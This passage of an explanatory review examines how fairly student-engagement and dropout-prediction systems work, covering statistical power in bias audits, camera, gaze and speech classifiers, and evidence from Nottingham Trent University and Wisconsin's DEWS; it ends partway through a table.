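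A simpler explanation is that far more pupils in the larger country needed help. If their risk scores were higher on average, a single threshold would produce more false flags and fewer misses there, as the researchers found. Borsboom's proof about unequal error rates suggests that even an unbiased test would produce a similar pattern. Both explanations could be partly right, and the study was not designed to separate them.

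Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on head counts of demographic groups. A university could have plenty of data on women, or on Asian students, and still have few examples of a student who downloads everything on Monday and returns only to submit the assignment. Adding more women to the training data would help that student only if some of them worked the same way.

### Audits that found little difference

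Some audits have found models that work about equally well for every group tested. In *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) used a school year of data from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform. They grouped the students by demographic features and by how they typically used the platform. Models of emotion trained on one group worked similarly well on the others, and training a separate model for each group helped only slightly.

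This result seems to conflict with the urban and rural one, but it came from a far larger sample. When the researchers retrained on smaller samples, models trained on fewer than 1,500 cases were unstable, which made it hard to interpret how well they transferred to other groups. The MATHia detectors were trained on well under that number. Some apparent failures to transfer between groups may therefore be due to unstable models.

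*ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2025) cites another reassuring audit, by Zambrano and colleagues (2024). It found that detectors of careless mistakes and a standard method of estimating what a student knows performed nearly equally across groups defined by race, gender, family income, special needs and whether the student was still learning English.

The wider research is less reassuring. According to Baker and colleagues, models in American studies have typically been less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. Four of five American studies of socio-economic status found lower accuracy for poorer students. Some models were more accurate for female students and others for male students. The few European studies of gender found only small effects, and one of them, on a spelling exercise, found slightly better accuracy for non-native speakers.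 Several of these studies concern essay scoring or speech, where language matters more than in login counts, so they are only indirect evidence about participation signals.

The reviewers noticed that recent American studies of race tended to find smaller effects than earlier ones. They suggest that earlier researchers may have left small effects unpublished, or that newer studies may cover a wider range of settings. If small effects did go unpublished, the earlier literature overstates how biased a typical model is.

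### How many students an audit needs

Random variation can also make a fair model look biased, particularly when the auditor uses ABROCA, because random differences between the two groups' ROC curves add up instead of cancelling out. Borchers and Baker simulated a model with an AUC of 0.8 in each of two equally sized groups and measured nonzero ABROCA values, even though the true value was zero.

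| Cases in the test data | Median ABROCA from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 cases, 95% of the simulated results fell in a range that began at about 0.03 and so excluded zero. A researcher who treated this range as an ordinary confidence interval would conclude that a fair model was biased. Chance values were higher still when one group was much larger than the other or when one outcome was rare. Both conditions are common in education, where minority groups are small and relatively few students drop out of some programmes.

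Gardner's audit is fairly safe from this problem. Its test data had about 25,000 learners per course, and if the ABROCA expected by chance keeps shrinking with the square root of the sample size, it would be about 0.005 for a sample that large. The average gaps of 0.018 to 0.035 are well above this, though unequal numbers of men and women would raise the chance value somewhat. An ABROCA of 0.03 from a single seminar would not be evidence of bias.

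In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers proposes a test of whether chance could explain a model's ABROCA value. The auditor randomly shuffles the group labels many times to remove any connection between group and accuracy, and recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values exceed the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

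The test prevents many false alarms, but a small audit can still miss real bias. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. In Borchers's simulations, detecting a difference of 0.1 in AUC with 80% power took about 1,000 test cases, divided equally between the groups. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 cases. When one group made up 90% of the data, power was low even with 2,000 cases and a difference of 0.1.

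Test sets in university studies rarely exceed 2,000 cases, because researchers typically keep only a fifth of their data for testing. A university with 5,000 students would have about 1,000 test cases, perhaps 100 of them from a minority that makes up a tenth of the student body. An audit of that size could easily find no significant difference even when the model is much less accurate for the minority. A finding of "no significant bias" can therefore reflect the small sample as much as the model, and it is hard to interpret unless the report gives the number of students in each group and the margin of error.

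Pooling data from several universities would increase statistical power, as Borchers suggests. It would also mix courses and populations, and Ocumpaugh's detectors got worse when urban, suburban and rural data were combined. An auditor can avoid some of this by pooling only the test results and leaving each university's model unchanged.

### Students whose group nobody records

Many models are never audited because nobody has recorded which groups the students belong to. Baker and colleagues describe how the rules can encourage this. In the United States, a researcher who collects demographic data may need parents' consent, while one who collects only clicks, and so can't test for bias, may not. Baker and colleagues also warn that stricter privacy laws under consideration in many countries could prevent companies from collecting demographic data or from keeping it until students' results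 are known.

Companies have reasons not to check their products for bias, since publishing flaws helps competitors and risks lawsuits. Baker and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish bias checks for educational software above a certain scale, perhaps 1,000 active users, with some protection from liability for firms that follow required security practices. This would improve the evidence, but students would have to trust companies with more sensitive information, and a breach could do more harm than a biased prediction.

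The dilemma is particularly difficult for disability, which students can often choose not to disclose. The review found only one American and one European study of bias affecting disabled learners. The European study, by Riazy and colleagues, found that a system for predicting course outcomes was systematically inaccurate for students who had declared a disability. Lee, Belitz and colleagues (2025) investigated the causes of bias related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in predictions of student performance. Nasiar and colleagues cite this study as an example of work on neurodivergent students, but ADHD is only one form of neurodivergence, and students with autism or dyslexia may use a course site differently.

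For *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Disclosing ADHD to AI-based Educational Technologies*, Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen interviewed 20 students with ADHD about telling educational software about their condition. Disclosure might bring more personalized support, but it also raises concerns about privacy, re-identification and pressure to disclose.

Nondisclosure can distort an audit, especially when a model's error rate differs between students who disclose a condition and those who don't. Suppose 1,000 students are doing well, 100 of them have ADHD, and a model wrongly flags 40% of those with ADHD and 15% of the rest. If a random half of the students with ADHD disclose it, the other half are counted in the comparison group, raising its false flag rate to only about 16%. The measured gap is 24 percentage points, close to the true 25. Suppose instead that those who disclose already receive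 support and work in more conventional ways, so the model wrongly flags 20% of them and 60% of those who don't disclose. The auditor would find rates of 20% and 17%, and would probably conclude that ADHD made little difference.

Broad categories cause a related problem. Nasiar and colleagues chose to analyse students who named a particular West African nationality, partly because they expected the category "Black" to be more mixed. But the comparison group was also mixed, and included nine students from the Caribbean, four white students and three East Asian students. The group's AUC of 0.66 may not describe any of its members well. Baker and colleagues note that American studies usually ignore differences within racial groups, such as those between recent immigrants and people whose families have lived in the country for generations.

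They also list characteristics that no study in their review had tested, including religion, age, transgender status and being the child of a migrant worker. Some of these could plausibly affect participation signals, as age did at the Open University.

### Quiet students as an untested group

These audits also miss quiet students, which can happen even when researchers look beyond official categories, as in the MATHia study. Nasiar and colleagues coded only two students as having a neutral interpersonal style, for which their example is "shy". That was below the minimum of ten, so the audit can't show whether the detectors worked for shy students.

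Those classrooms probably had more than two shy students. The researchers would have put a student who wrote "kind" and "good at math" but didn't mention being shy in other groups, and most students wrote nothing that could be coded as an interpersonal style. Shyness is also only one of the reasons students gave Severe and colleagues for speaking little, so a survey of how students describe themselves, however large, would miss many quiet students.

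The audit by Jensen and colleagues comes closer, because it grouped students partly by how they used the platform. Its good result doesn't carry over to quiet students, since someone who uses mathematics software in an unusual way may be talkative in class. But the method can be applied to quiet students, and it largely avoids the problem of missing group data. A university that already counts forum posts can identify the students who post least without asking anyone about their health or ethnicity.

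The auditor would still need to know which of those students were engaged. Judging this by the same post counts would be circular, and an observer who judges engagement by visible participation could make the same mistakes as the model. Short private interviews would be better, as long as the interviewers didn't know which students the model had flagged.

Such an audit need not be very large. If the false flag rates differed as much as in the invented class (16% and 69%), about 15 engaged students from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. To detect a smaller difference, such as 15% and 25%, the auditor would need about 250 engaged students from each group. If a fifth of students are quiet and three-quarters of those are engaged, a university would need about 1,700 students to find 250 engaged quiet ones. Identifying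 250 engaged students in each group would take about 670 interviews, or roughly 170 hours at 15 minutes each.

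## Tests of classifiers that use cameras, sensors and speech

A camera can record a student who reads for an hour without clicking, whom a course log would show as inactive. Researchers have built engagement classifiers that work from video, sometimes with a smartwatch or a microphone as well. They usually test them by checking how often the software agrees with human raters, so the results depend heavily on what those raters looked for. (European Union law now prohibits most systems that infer emotions in schools and universities.)

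### From a face to a score

The software searches each image for a face and crops the image to it. It then estimates where the student is looking, how they are holding their head and what expression they have, or passes the cropped face to a neural network that learns its own features. Developers train the network on images that people have rated, so it predicts the rating a person would have given. The software combines these predictions over time into a score or a flag.

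Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to estimating students' attention in real time. *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a system that takes about a twentieth of a second per estimate, though on a powerful graphics processor that few schools would own.

Classifiers that read facial expressions lose some students at the first step, when the software looks for a face. In *Automatic Recognition of Student Engagement using Deep Learning and Facial Expression* (Mohamad Nezami, Dras and colleagues, 2018), the software failed to find a face in fewer than 1% of images, usually because something covered it, and the researchers deleted those images. Their students were working alone at a computer, and failures would probably be more common in a lesson where students bend over their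 notebooks.

A system in live use can't delete the difficult moments, so when it doesn't detect a student's face, it has to count the student as inattentive, repeat the last score or leave a gap. Counting a student who is writing as inattentive would be a mistake, but leaving a gap would mean the same student goes unrecorded.

### How a rating scheme defines engagement

Mohamad Nezami and colleagues filmed 20 secondary school students, aged 14 to 16, as they explored a virtual world to find out why an animal species was dying out. Psychology undergraduates then rated still images from the videos. They first marked each student as on-task if the student was looking at the screen or down at the keyboard, and off-task if the student was looking elsewhere or had closed eyes. They also judged whether the student seemed satisfied (which included a neutral mood), confused or bored, and a fixed rule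 combined the two ratings.

| | Satisfied | Confused | Bored |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-task | Engaged | Engaged | Disengaged |
| Off-task | Disengaged | Disengaged | Disengaged |

This rule classifies a contented student as disengaged if she looks out of the window while working out the answer, and as engaged if she looks at the screen while thinking about something else. Its merits are that it treats confusion as compatible with engagement and is explicit enough for anyone who disagrees with the definition to see exactly where.

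At least six people rated each image, and their agreement was 0.59 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If that figure applies to the final labels, which were split almost evenly between engaged and disengaged, two raters would agree on about 80% of images. The researchers also discarded images that several raters couldn't decide on, which makes the test easier than classifying students in a real lesson. An audit against these labels would not reveal the mistake about the student at the window, for the same reason as with the biased observer in the class of 1,000.

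Newer systems can judge many more details, but people still have to choose which ones. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer written questions about images, to rate student engagement. The researchers showed the model frames from short videos and asked 15 yes-or-no questions, including whether the student often glanced away from the screen, fidgeted, leaned forward or had a passive posture with little movement. The model then gave an engagement level from 0 to 3. With these questions, moving too much or too little could count against a student.

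The researchers used the model to identify doubtful human labels, not to monitor students. They tested it mainly on EngageNet, a collection of videos of 127 adults using a learning website. Three experts had rated each video, and at best the model chose the same level as the experts for 51% of videos. The researchers also asked ten people with experience of emotion analysis to rate 50 of the videos. Their answers matched the experts' only 46% of the time, although 89% were within one level. Being within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because somebody who always answered "engaged", the second-highest level, would meet it on every video except those labelled "not engaged".

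If experienced people reproduce fewer than half of the labels, a program that reproduces 70% of them has probably learned some of the original raters' habits as well as something about engagement.

Vedernikov and colleagues found that many of their improved classifier's remaining errors involved people who followed the video quietly, with a steady gaze and little facial movement. Experts had rated these people "highly engaged", but the classifier tended to put them one level lower. It recognised high engagement more reliably in animated people. This resembles the problem of the quiet student, except that the missing signal is facial expression rather than speech. The researchers don't report how often the classifier made this error, and a drop from the highest level to the second-highest would not trigger a warning meant for the bottom two. The error would matter more if a teacher used the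 scores to compare students, because those with still faces would regularly rank too low.

The source of the labels can also change which signals seem useful. On EngageNet, head position predicted the experts' ratings better than gaze or facial movements did. On DREAMS, a smaller dataset in which 32 people rated their own engagement, the same classifier achieved a weighted F1 score of only 0.19 out of 1 using head position alone. A new training method raised this to 0.41. Observers may rely too much on head position, but the DREAMS participants were watching clips chosen to provoke emotions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

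### Men and women in DAiSEE

DAiSEE is a widely used collection of 9,068 ten-second videos of people learning online. Ten crowd workers rated the engagement shown in each video on a four-level scale from very low to very high. Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed these ratings in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model* and found that the workers judged women to be more engaged than men on average. The most common rating was "very high" for women and "high" for men.

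A model that the researchers trained on these ratings reproduced the difference.

| Model's prediction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Very low or low | 0% | 0% |
| High | 77% | 57% |
| Very high | 23% | 43% |

The researchers measured the similarity of the two distributions by their correlation, which was 0.897. They then trained another version with a penalty for relying on the features that a separate part of the network used to recognise gender. The penalty raised the correlation to 0.999.

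Correlation can be high even when a model's predictions differ considerably between groups. The first model gave women the top rating almost twice as often as men, yet the correlation was 0.897. If the scale had only the top two levels, the correlation would have been exactly 1, because "high" was the more common prediction for both groups. MADD, which adds up the differences in proportions, would be 0.40 for the same predictions.

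Even identical distributions wouldn't show that the model judges either group correctly. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are engaged, and a model rates 60 of each group as engaged. The distributions match, but the model could be right about every man while rating 40 engaged women as disengaged and all 40 disengaged women as engaged.

It is also unclear whether the distributions should match. Thiering and colleagues acknowledge that the crowd workers may have been biased, or that the women in the videos may really have been more engaged, and that it may be impossible to tell which. They still conclude that an ideal classifier would give both groups the same distribution. That aim would be sensible if the workers were biased, but if the women were more engaged, the model would have to underrate some of them to achieve it.

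A smaller test gives better evidence that the method helped. The researchers repeatedly drew 168 images with equal numbers of men and women at each labeled rating. The original model still rated the men lower, and the new model rated the two groups more similarly. This result doesn't depend on men and women being equally engaged in the full dataset, but it assumes that a given label means the same thing for both.

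The penalty may have made the model less accurate. The F1 score for women at the top level fell from 0.50 to 0.37, while for women at the second-highest level it rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The original model's overall accuracy was 54.9%. The new model's accuracy started at 54.5% and dropped to 48% with further training, slightly below the 49% achieved by answering "high" every time. The researchers suggest that the model may have lost some accuracy because it no longer copied the workers' bias, which is possible but can't be tested with the same workers' ratings.

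Neither model would be much help in finding disengaged students. About 94% of the labels in DAiSEE are "high" or "very high", and the original model identified no images from the two lower levels. If a university used it to flag those levels, the false flag rate would be about 0% and the miss rate 100% for both men and women, so the model would pass a test of equal error rates. High accuracy can also hide this failure. Thiering and colleagues also ran a model based on earlier research, which was 93% accurate once they merged the top two levels, but rating every student as engaged would be 94% accurate.

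### Attention and smartwatches in DIPSER

DIPSER, a dataset from real classes, avoids some of the limitations of webcam clips. It covers 57 people in nine kinds of activity, from lectures to robotics experiments, and combines video with heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch. Experts rated each person's attention every second on a scale from 1 to 5. Fragkiadakis and colleagues trained models to predict the average expert rating from the previous ten seconds of data.

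The researchers' preparation of the data limited what a fairness audit could find. Software estimated the participants' gender and age from their faces, so some people may be in the wrong group. The software classified about 95% of participants as white, and the researchers left race out of the audit because there were too few others to compare. They also removed frames where the face was hidden or out of view, along with participants who had too little sensor data. The reported errors therefore show how well the models work while a student's face is visible, but give little indication of how well they work for a student who spends the lesson looking down at a notebook.

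The final test used nine people, six women and three men, and only one was in the oldest age group (over 26). The best model was wrong by an average of 0.283 points. Giving everybody the average rating from the training data would have produced an error of 0.312, so the model reduced the error by about 9%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the camera. A model that used only the smartwatch had an error of 0.313.

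The gap between the age groups with the largest and smallest errors was 0.126 points, more than four times the model's advantage over the constant guess. This gap is hard to attribute to age because one of the four groups contains a single person, who might have had an unusual way of paying attention. The gap between men and women was much smaller, at 0.015 points.

The researchers tried to narrow both gaps by adding a penalty for unequal errors during training. They chose the penalty's strength using nine validation students, then tested the models on the nine new students.

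| Gap in average error | Validation students, without and with penalty | New students, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.020 and 0.005 | 0.015 and 0.022 |
| Best and worst age groups | 0.105 and 0.093 | 0.126 and 0.150 |

The penalty narrowed both gaps for the validation students, whom the researchers had used to tune it, and reduced their gender gap by 75%. However, it widened both gaps for new students, and narrowed their gender gap in only four of ten training runs. Fragkiadakis and colleagues repeated the experiment with different divisions of the 57 participants and again found no consistent benefit.

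Average error also doesn't show whether ratings are too high or too low. Rating an attentive student 0.3 points too low counts the same as rating an inattentive one 0.3 points too high, so these figures can't be converted into false flag rates and miss rates. Two groups could have the same average error even if one had more false flags and the other had more misses.

### Skin tone, lighting and camera angle

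Early evidence from classroom video suggested, but only weakly, that emotion classifiers make more errors on students with darker skin. *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis* (Ashwin and Biswas, 2024) compared two programs that labeled the emotions of 53 students in science lessons. One group worked at laptops, and the other moved around a room acting out scientific processes. The programs disagreed on 17% of the labels, too many to check by hand, so the researchers treated each program in turn as the standard for the other. They report more misclassification among students with darker skin but give no rates. Disagreement is also a poor substitute for error, because if both programs mistake a student's concentration for sadness, the label counts as correct.

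In *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings*, Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues (2025) found that skin tone, camera angle, lighting and image resolution significantly affected estimates of students' emotions in three learning environments. They point out that developers usually train emotion-detection models on adult faces in controlled settings.

*Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms?* (Sadashiva, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures, covering 69 students aged 11 to 18 and about 55,000 video frames. Three programs estimated how pleasant (valence) and how energetic (arousal) each student's emotion was. The researchers grouped the students by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The table gives the average error for valence.

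| | EmoNet | HSEmotion | iMotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 0.179 | 0.211 | 0.240 |
| Type VI | 0.230 | 0.262 | 0.312 |
| Increase | 28% | 24% | 30% |

In all three programs, errors rose at every step from skin type I (the lightest) to type VI (the darkest), for both arousal and valence. But the choice of program mattered at least as much as skin tone. EmoNet was more accurate for students with the darkest skin than iMotions, a commercial product, was for those with the lightest.

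With 69 students and six skin types, the average group has fewer than 12 students, and thousands of frames of the same student don't make up for that. Something else about a few students, such as glasses or where they sat, could explain part of the difference. The steady increase makes chance a less likely explanation, but the three programs' results aren't independent confirmations because all three analysed the same students.

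Sadashiva and colleagues also compared pairs of images that differed in only one respect. The average effect (Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations) was 1.07 for lighting, 1.04 for camera angle, 0.92 for skin tone and 0.76 for resolution. A student who always sits by a bright window, or at the far end of the row, could therefore be misread about as badly as one whose skin tone the software handles poorly. An audit by ethnicity or gender would not detect this, and more weeks of video would not correct it if students keep the same seats.

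How these errors in reading emotions would affect an engagement score depends on how a system uses the emotions. The emotions that programs detect may be only loosely related to engagement. In *Evaluating Web-trained Facial Expression Recognition in Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Anindho, Venkatesha and Blanchard, 2026), 27 students solved a problem in groups of three, then watched recordings of themselves and reported when they had felt curious, confused, frustrated or disengaged, among other states. Across these states, the programs most often labelled the students' faces "neutral". A system that took a neutral face as a sign of boredom would misread many curious students, while one that took it as a sign of attention would miss many disengaged ones.

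### What a steady gaze can mean

Eye tracking measures attention more directly than reading facial expressions does, but the same gaze can accompany opposite states of mind. In *It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 16 adults with ADHD, two of them still waiting for a formal diagnosis, each watched two video lectures while a device recorded where they looked. The researchers then replayed the lectures to each participant with their gaze drawn on top and asked what they had been thinking.

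Seven participants stared at one point on the screen for several seconds when they were bored and had mentally "checked out". One of them looked at a smiley face on a slide for 6.7 seconds without realising where his eyes were. But some participants fixed their gaze deliberately, concentrating on a single element when a slide was too crowded so that they could follow the speech. One looked at the speaker for about half of his viewing time on such a slide because he feared losing himself in the text.

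Eye movements were just as ambiguous. One participant's gaze moved along the lines of a slide as if he were reading, but he told the researchers, "Don't be fooled. I didn't read the text." Others glanced at captions or decorations to revive their attention, and a classifier might record those glances as distraction. All 16 said they used other activities, such as colouring, crafts or note-taking, to stay stimulated during lectures, though several admitted that these could also distract them.

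In the measurement model, this is a problem with the slope, so a separate threshold for students with ADHD wouldn't solve it. The system needs other information, such as what was on the slide or what the student later remembers. The vision-language questionnaire, by contrast, includes an item on whether the student's gaze stays in one direction, apparently as a sign of focus.

Zhu and colleagues studied only people with ADHD, so their results can't show whether gaze is easier to interpret in people without it. The study also took place in a laboratory, where participants knew that someone was watching, and it did not test a classifier. It does provide clear counterexamples to the rule that looking at the screen means paying attention. Participants answered 92% of the quiz questions correctly on average, so they were not ignoring the lectures, but two questions per video were too few to distinguish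 good attention from moderate attention.

### How speech errors change the count

Systems that use microphones to count who spoke don't have to interpret faces. Their software has to detect that somebody is talking, identify the speaker and, if it counts words or analyses what students say, turn the speech into text. Errors at each stage affect the count differently.

Developers usually report the word error rate, which adds up the words that the software replaces, leaves out or invents:

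word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken.

Speech recognisers tend to make more errors with children, speakers of dialects that are rare in the training recordings, and people speaking a second language. Most systems are trained on adults, whose voices and pronunciation differ from young children's, and classroom noise makes recognition harder for everyone. But a high error rate doesn't necessarily lead to a low participation score, because a word count still includes misrecognised words and leaves out only those the recogniser misses.

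Suppose two students each say 200 words. For the first, the software substitutes 10 words, omits 6 and adds 4. For the second, who speaks with an unfamiliar accent, it substitutes 20, omits 36 and adds 4.

| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 200 | 200 |
| Word error rate | 10% | 30% |
| Words counted | 198 | 168 |

The second student's error rate is three times the first's, but the word count is only 15% lower. The gap in word counts would widen if the system discarded passages it was unsure about. If it discarded a third of the second student's recognised words and none of the first's, the first student's count would stay at 198 and the second's would fall to 112. An auditor therefore needs to know how many words each group loses, which the overall word error rate doesn't show.

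Software can miscount speaking turns even when it doesn't need to transcribe them. It may not detect a soft-spoken student, especially when the microphone is near the teacher. If a student pauses to find a word in a second language, the software may split one long answer into two short turns, which would increase the number of turns and reduce their average length. The student would then appear more or less engaged depending on which of these measures the system uses.

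Confusing one voice with another, by contrast, can make a quiet child seem more talkative. If one child in a pair takes 40 turns, the other takes 10, and the software credits a fifth of each child's turns to the other, the talkative child ends up with 34 turns (40 − 8 + 2) and the quiet child with 16 (10 − 2 + 8), which is 60% more than the quiet child took. This might prevent an engaged child from being wrongly flagged as disengaged, but it could also hide a disengaged child who needed attention.

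A school could measure these errors by having people count the turns and words in a sample of its own recordings. It could then compare their counts with the software's for younger and older pupils, speakers of different dialects, and first- and second-language speakers. Accuracy figures from quiet recordings of single adults would be a poor substitute.

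## Evidence from systems used in schools and universities

The best argument for monitoring engagement is that it can show a student is in trouble before grades do. A first-year student who stops attending in October might not receive a mark until January, and might have left by then. Login and library records could alert a tutor within two weeks. Supporters also argue that it is fairer to judge students by their conduct than by their background, because they can start attending class again but can't change their ethnicity or the neighbourhood they grew up in.

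### Conduct and background at Nottingham Trent University

Much of the evidence for both arguments comes from Nottingham Trent University (NTU) in England, which built one of the UK's first learning analytics systems. Foster and Siddle (2019), in *The effectiveness of learning analytics for identifying at-risk students in higher education*, tested the "no-engagement" alerts that the system sends to tutors. They studied two cohorts of first-year undergraduates, in which 14 days in a row without recorded activity triggered an alert. The alerts identified students who would not progress, or would get poor results, more efficiently than widening participation status, which marks students from groups under-represented in higher education. A journal editorial, *Thinking critically about learning analytics, student outcomes, and equity of attainment*, adds that students with more alerts had worse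 results.

Other figures from NTU show that background is an imprecise guide to how students will do. Crowson (2018), in *Using Data to Support Individual Students*, reports that 64% of widening participation students got a first or upper second-class degree, compared with 75% of other students. If the university had flagged the whole group as likely to miss that standard, it would have been wrong about nearly two in three. The gaps between engagement ratings were much larger. Of the first-year students whose most common rating in 2015–16 was "low", 9% progressed to the second year, compared with 81% of those rated "partial" and 95% of those rated "high".

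That 9% overstates how well the ratings work as an early warning, because the ratings cover the whole year. A student who leaves in November records no activity from then on, so the low rating is partly a result of leaving. An alert after 14 days is a better test, though some of the students who trigger it may already have decided to leave.

Foster and Siddle found that widening participation students had, on average, 43% higher odds of generating an alert than other students. If 10% of other students generated an alert, about 14% of widening participation students would. They see this as an advantage because the university can direct more support to disadvantaged students without using their background to select them. They argue that using demographic data could lead to unfair treatment of individuals.

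In *How student engagement data can support access and participation activity*, Maxwell (2024) goes further and calls engagement a "non-biased indicator" based on current effort. Neither source is independent of the system. Maxwell works for Kortext, which sells StREAM, the platform behind NTU's dashboard, and Foster has led the development of learning analytics at NTU since 2013.

Not every university separates students' behaviour from their background. *Using Predictive Analytics to Support Students and Reduce Attrition*, a review for the University of Westminster, drew on 56 studies and reports to compile 48 indicators for a possible predictive model, covering demographics, behaviour and attitudes. NTU left background out of its alert, but in 2018 tutors could see students' demographic details on the dashboard, and Crowson encouraged staff to use them to tailor their support. Background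 could therefore still influence how staff responded to an alert.

### Whether the alerts are fair to quiet students

Systems record study unevenly, which makes it hard to accept the claim that engagement data are unbiased. *Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023), published by TASO, a British centre for evidence on student outcomes, describes a system that draws on seven sources: logins to the course site, visits to its learning rooms, attendance, online submissions, use of online resources, building access and library loans. For attendance, each department decides which types of session to timetable centrally, and each lecturer decides whether to take a register. Two students who attend equally often can therefore have different records because of their lecturers' habits.

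*The impact of disadvantage on higher education engagement* compared disadvantaged students with others at a UK university on four measures of engagement. It found some signs that disadvantage affected engagement, but the effects differed between live and on-demand digital material. Which students look disengaged could therefore depend on how a university teaches or what it counts as engagement.

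This makes the 43% figure difficult to interpret. Suppose 137 of 1,000 widening participation students generate an alert, compared with 100 of 1,000 other students. The extra 37 students might all need help, or they might all be studying at home from downloaded material. In either case, the odds of an alert would be 43% higher for widening participation students. To tell the two cases apart, the university would have to find out how many alerts in each group were wrong.

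But NTU's alert is probably much safer for quiet students than a participation score would be. None of the seven sources counts speaking in class or posting in a forum, and a single recorded action is enough to prevent an alert. A student who downloads the readings once a week and says nothing in seminars would never trigger one. The alert is more likely to miss students who aren't studying, because logging in for a minute every week would also prevent it.

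The dashboard also gives every student a daily rating from 1 to 5, which is riskier for students who work offline. For each source, the system records only whether the student did anything that day, then combines the results into a weighted and smoothed score. Ten logins in a day count the same as one, which limits the advantage of frequent clicking, but a student who downloads a week's material on Monday still scores lower than one who logs in every day.

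Cox (2024), in *Randomised control trial of the Contact and Engagement Service*, suggests that NTU could trigger alerts sooner, or trigger them for low engagement instead of no engagement. Either change would probably identify more struggling students, but would also wrongly flag more students who rarely use the monitored systems.

### What happens after an alert

By autumn 2022, NTU was sending an alert when a first-year student had shown no activity for 10 days, or any other student for 14 days. A team of callers then tried to contact the student. The trial covered 3,351 first alerts, and staff removed about a third of these before making contact. Some were presumably false flags, because the student was on placement or a reading week, or a tutor had said that no call was needed. Staff also removed alerts for students who had opted out or were no longer on the enrolment list, so the share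 removed is not the false flag rate.

The Behavioural Insights Team, an independent evaluator, compared two ways of following up with students. One group received a phone call unless they declined it, and the other received an email inviting them to request one. After screening, 439 of 1,045 students in the first group spoke to a caller, compared with 32 of 1,162 in the second. But automatic calls did not increase engagement over the next ten days or in the first four weeks of the following term. The estimated effects were close to zero or slightly negative, and none was statistically significant.

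The trial had no group of students whom nobody contacted, so it does not show that alerts are useless. Students in the email group also received an automatic call if they generated a second alert, which blurs the comparison for the following term. Both main outcomes came from the system's own engagement ratings, so the trial would have recorded no improvement if a call persuaded a student to buy the textbook and study at home.

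Cox interviewed 13 of the students, and many who had received a call appreciated it. One said it had made them feel "cared about as an individual, instead of just a number". Others contacted a tutor or started going to lectures again. The interviewees had volunteered, with a £40 voucher as an incentive, and may have been more willing than most to re-engage.

Cox's team chose not to ask students directly why they had been inactive, to keep the research separate from the support calls. The interviews therefore can't show how often an alert was wrong about a student. At least one student volunteered that they had been inactive because they had transferred between courses.

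Retention figures from other universities are even harder to interpret. Think Digital Partners' *University of Essex supporting student engagement through data* (2023) reports that Essex identified 417 students as at risk in autumn 2021, of whom 372 later continued or completed their studies. These figures don't show how many of the 372 stayed because of the follow-up and how many were never likely to leave. The article also reports a 60% reduction in withdrawals among students with low engagement in their first term, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of this came from the support. Wonkhe, a British higher education website, calls the causal evidence that these systems support student success "weak".

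### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

The best-documented related system is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's education department launched in 2012 to predict which pupils in grades 5 to 8 would later graduate from high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including attendance, discipline, test scores, family income, race and features of the school. It did not use classroom participation, so it provides evidence about models that predict which pupils are at risk, but not about how software rates quiet pupils.

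Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders. The table applies their rounded results to 1,000 pupils.

| Risk label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low | 830 | 805 | 25 |

The labels did separate pupils by risk, since pupils labelled high-risk were about ten times as likely as those labelled low-risk not to graduate on time. But about 70% of the pupils labelled high-risk graduated on time, and about half of all pupils who did not graduate on time had been labelled moderate or low-risk. Some of the 77 high-risk pupils who graduated on time might have done so because the label brought them help, in which case the label was useful even though it counts as an error.

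The Markup (2023), an American news outlet that investigates technology, reported that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The figures came from the state's own 2021 analysis and became public two years later.

Perdomo and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite disparity. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated on time, DEWS had predicted about a 35% chance of doing so for white pupils and about 60% for non-white pupils. Its predictions were too pessimistic for both groups, but more so for white pupils. A school that helped the pupils with the worst scores first would reach white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out. For the same reason, it would reach disabled and low-income pupils after other pupils at equal risk.

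Both findings can be true if the state's figures are false flag rates, meaning the share of eventual graduates whom the system flagged. Suppose every pupil has either an 80% or a 97% chance of graduating, and the system flags everyone in the 80% group. That group includes 100 of 1,000 white pupils and 500 of 1,000 Black pupils.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 500 |
| Flagged but graduate | 80 | 400 |
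| All graduates | 953 | 885 |
| False flag rate | 8% | 45% |

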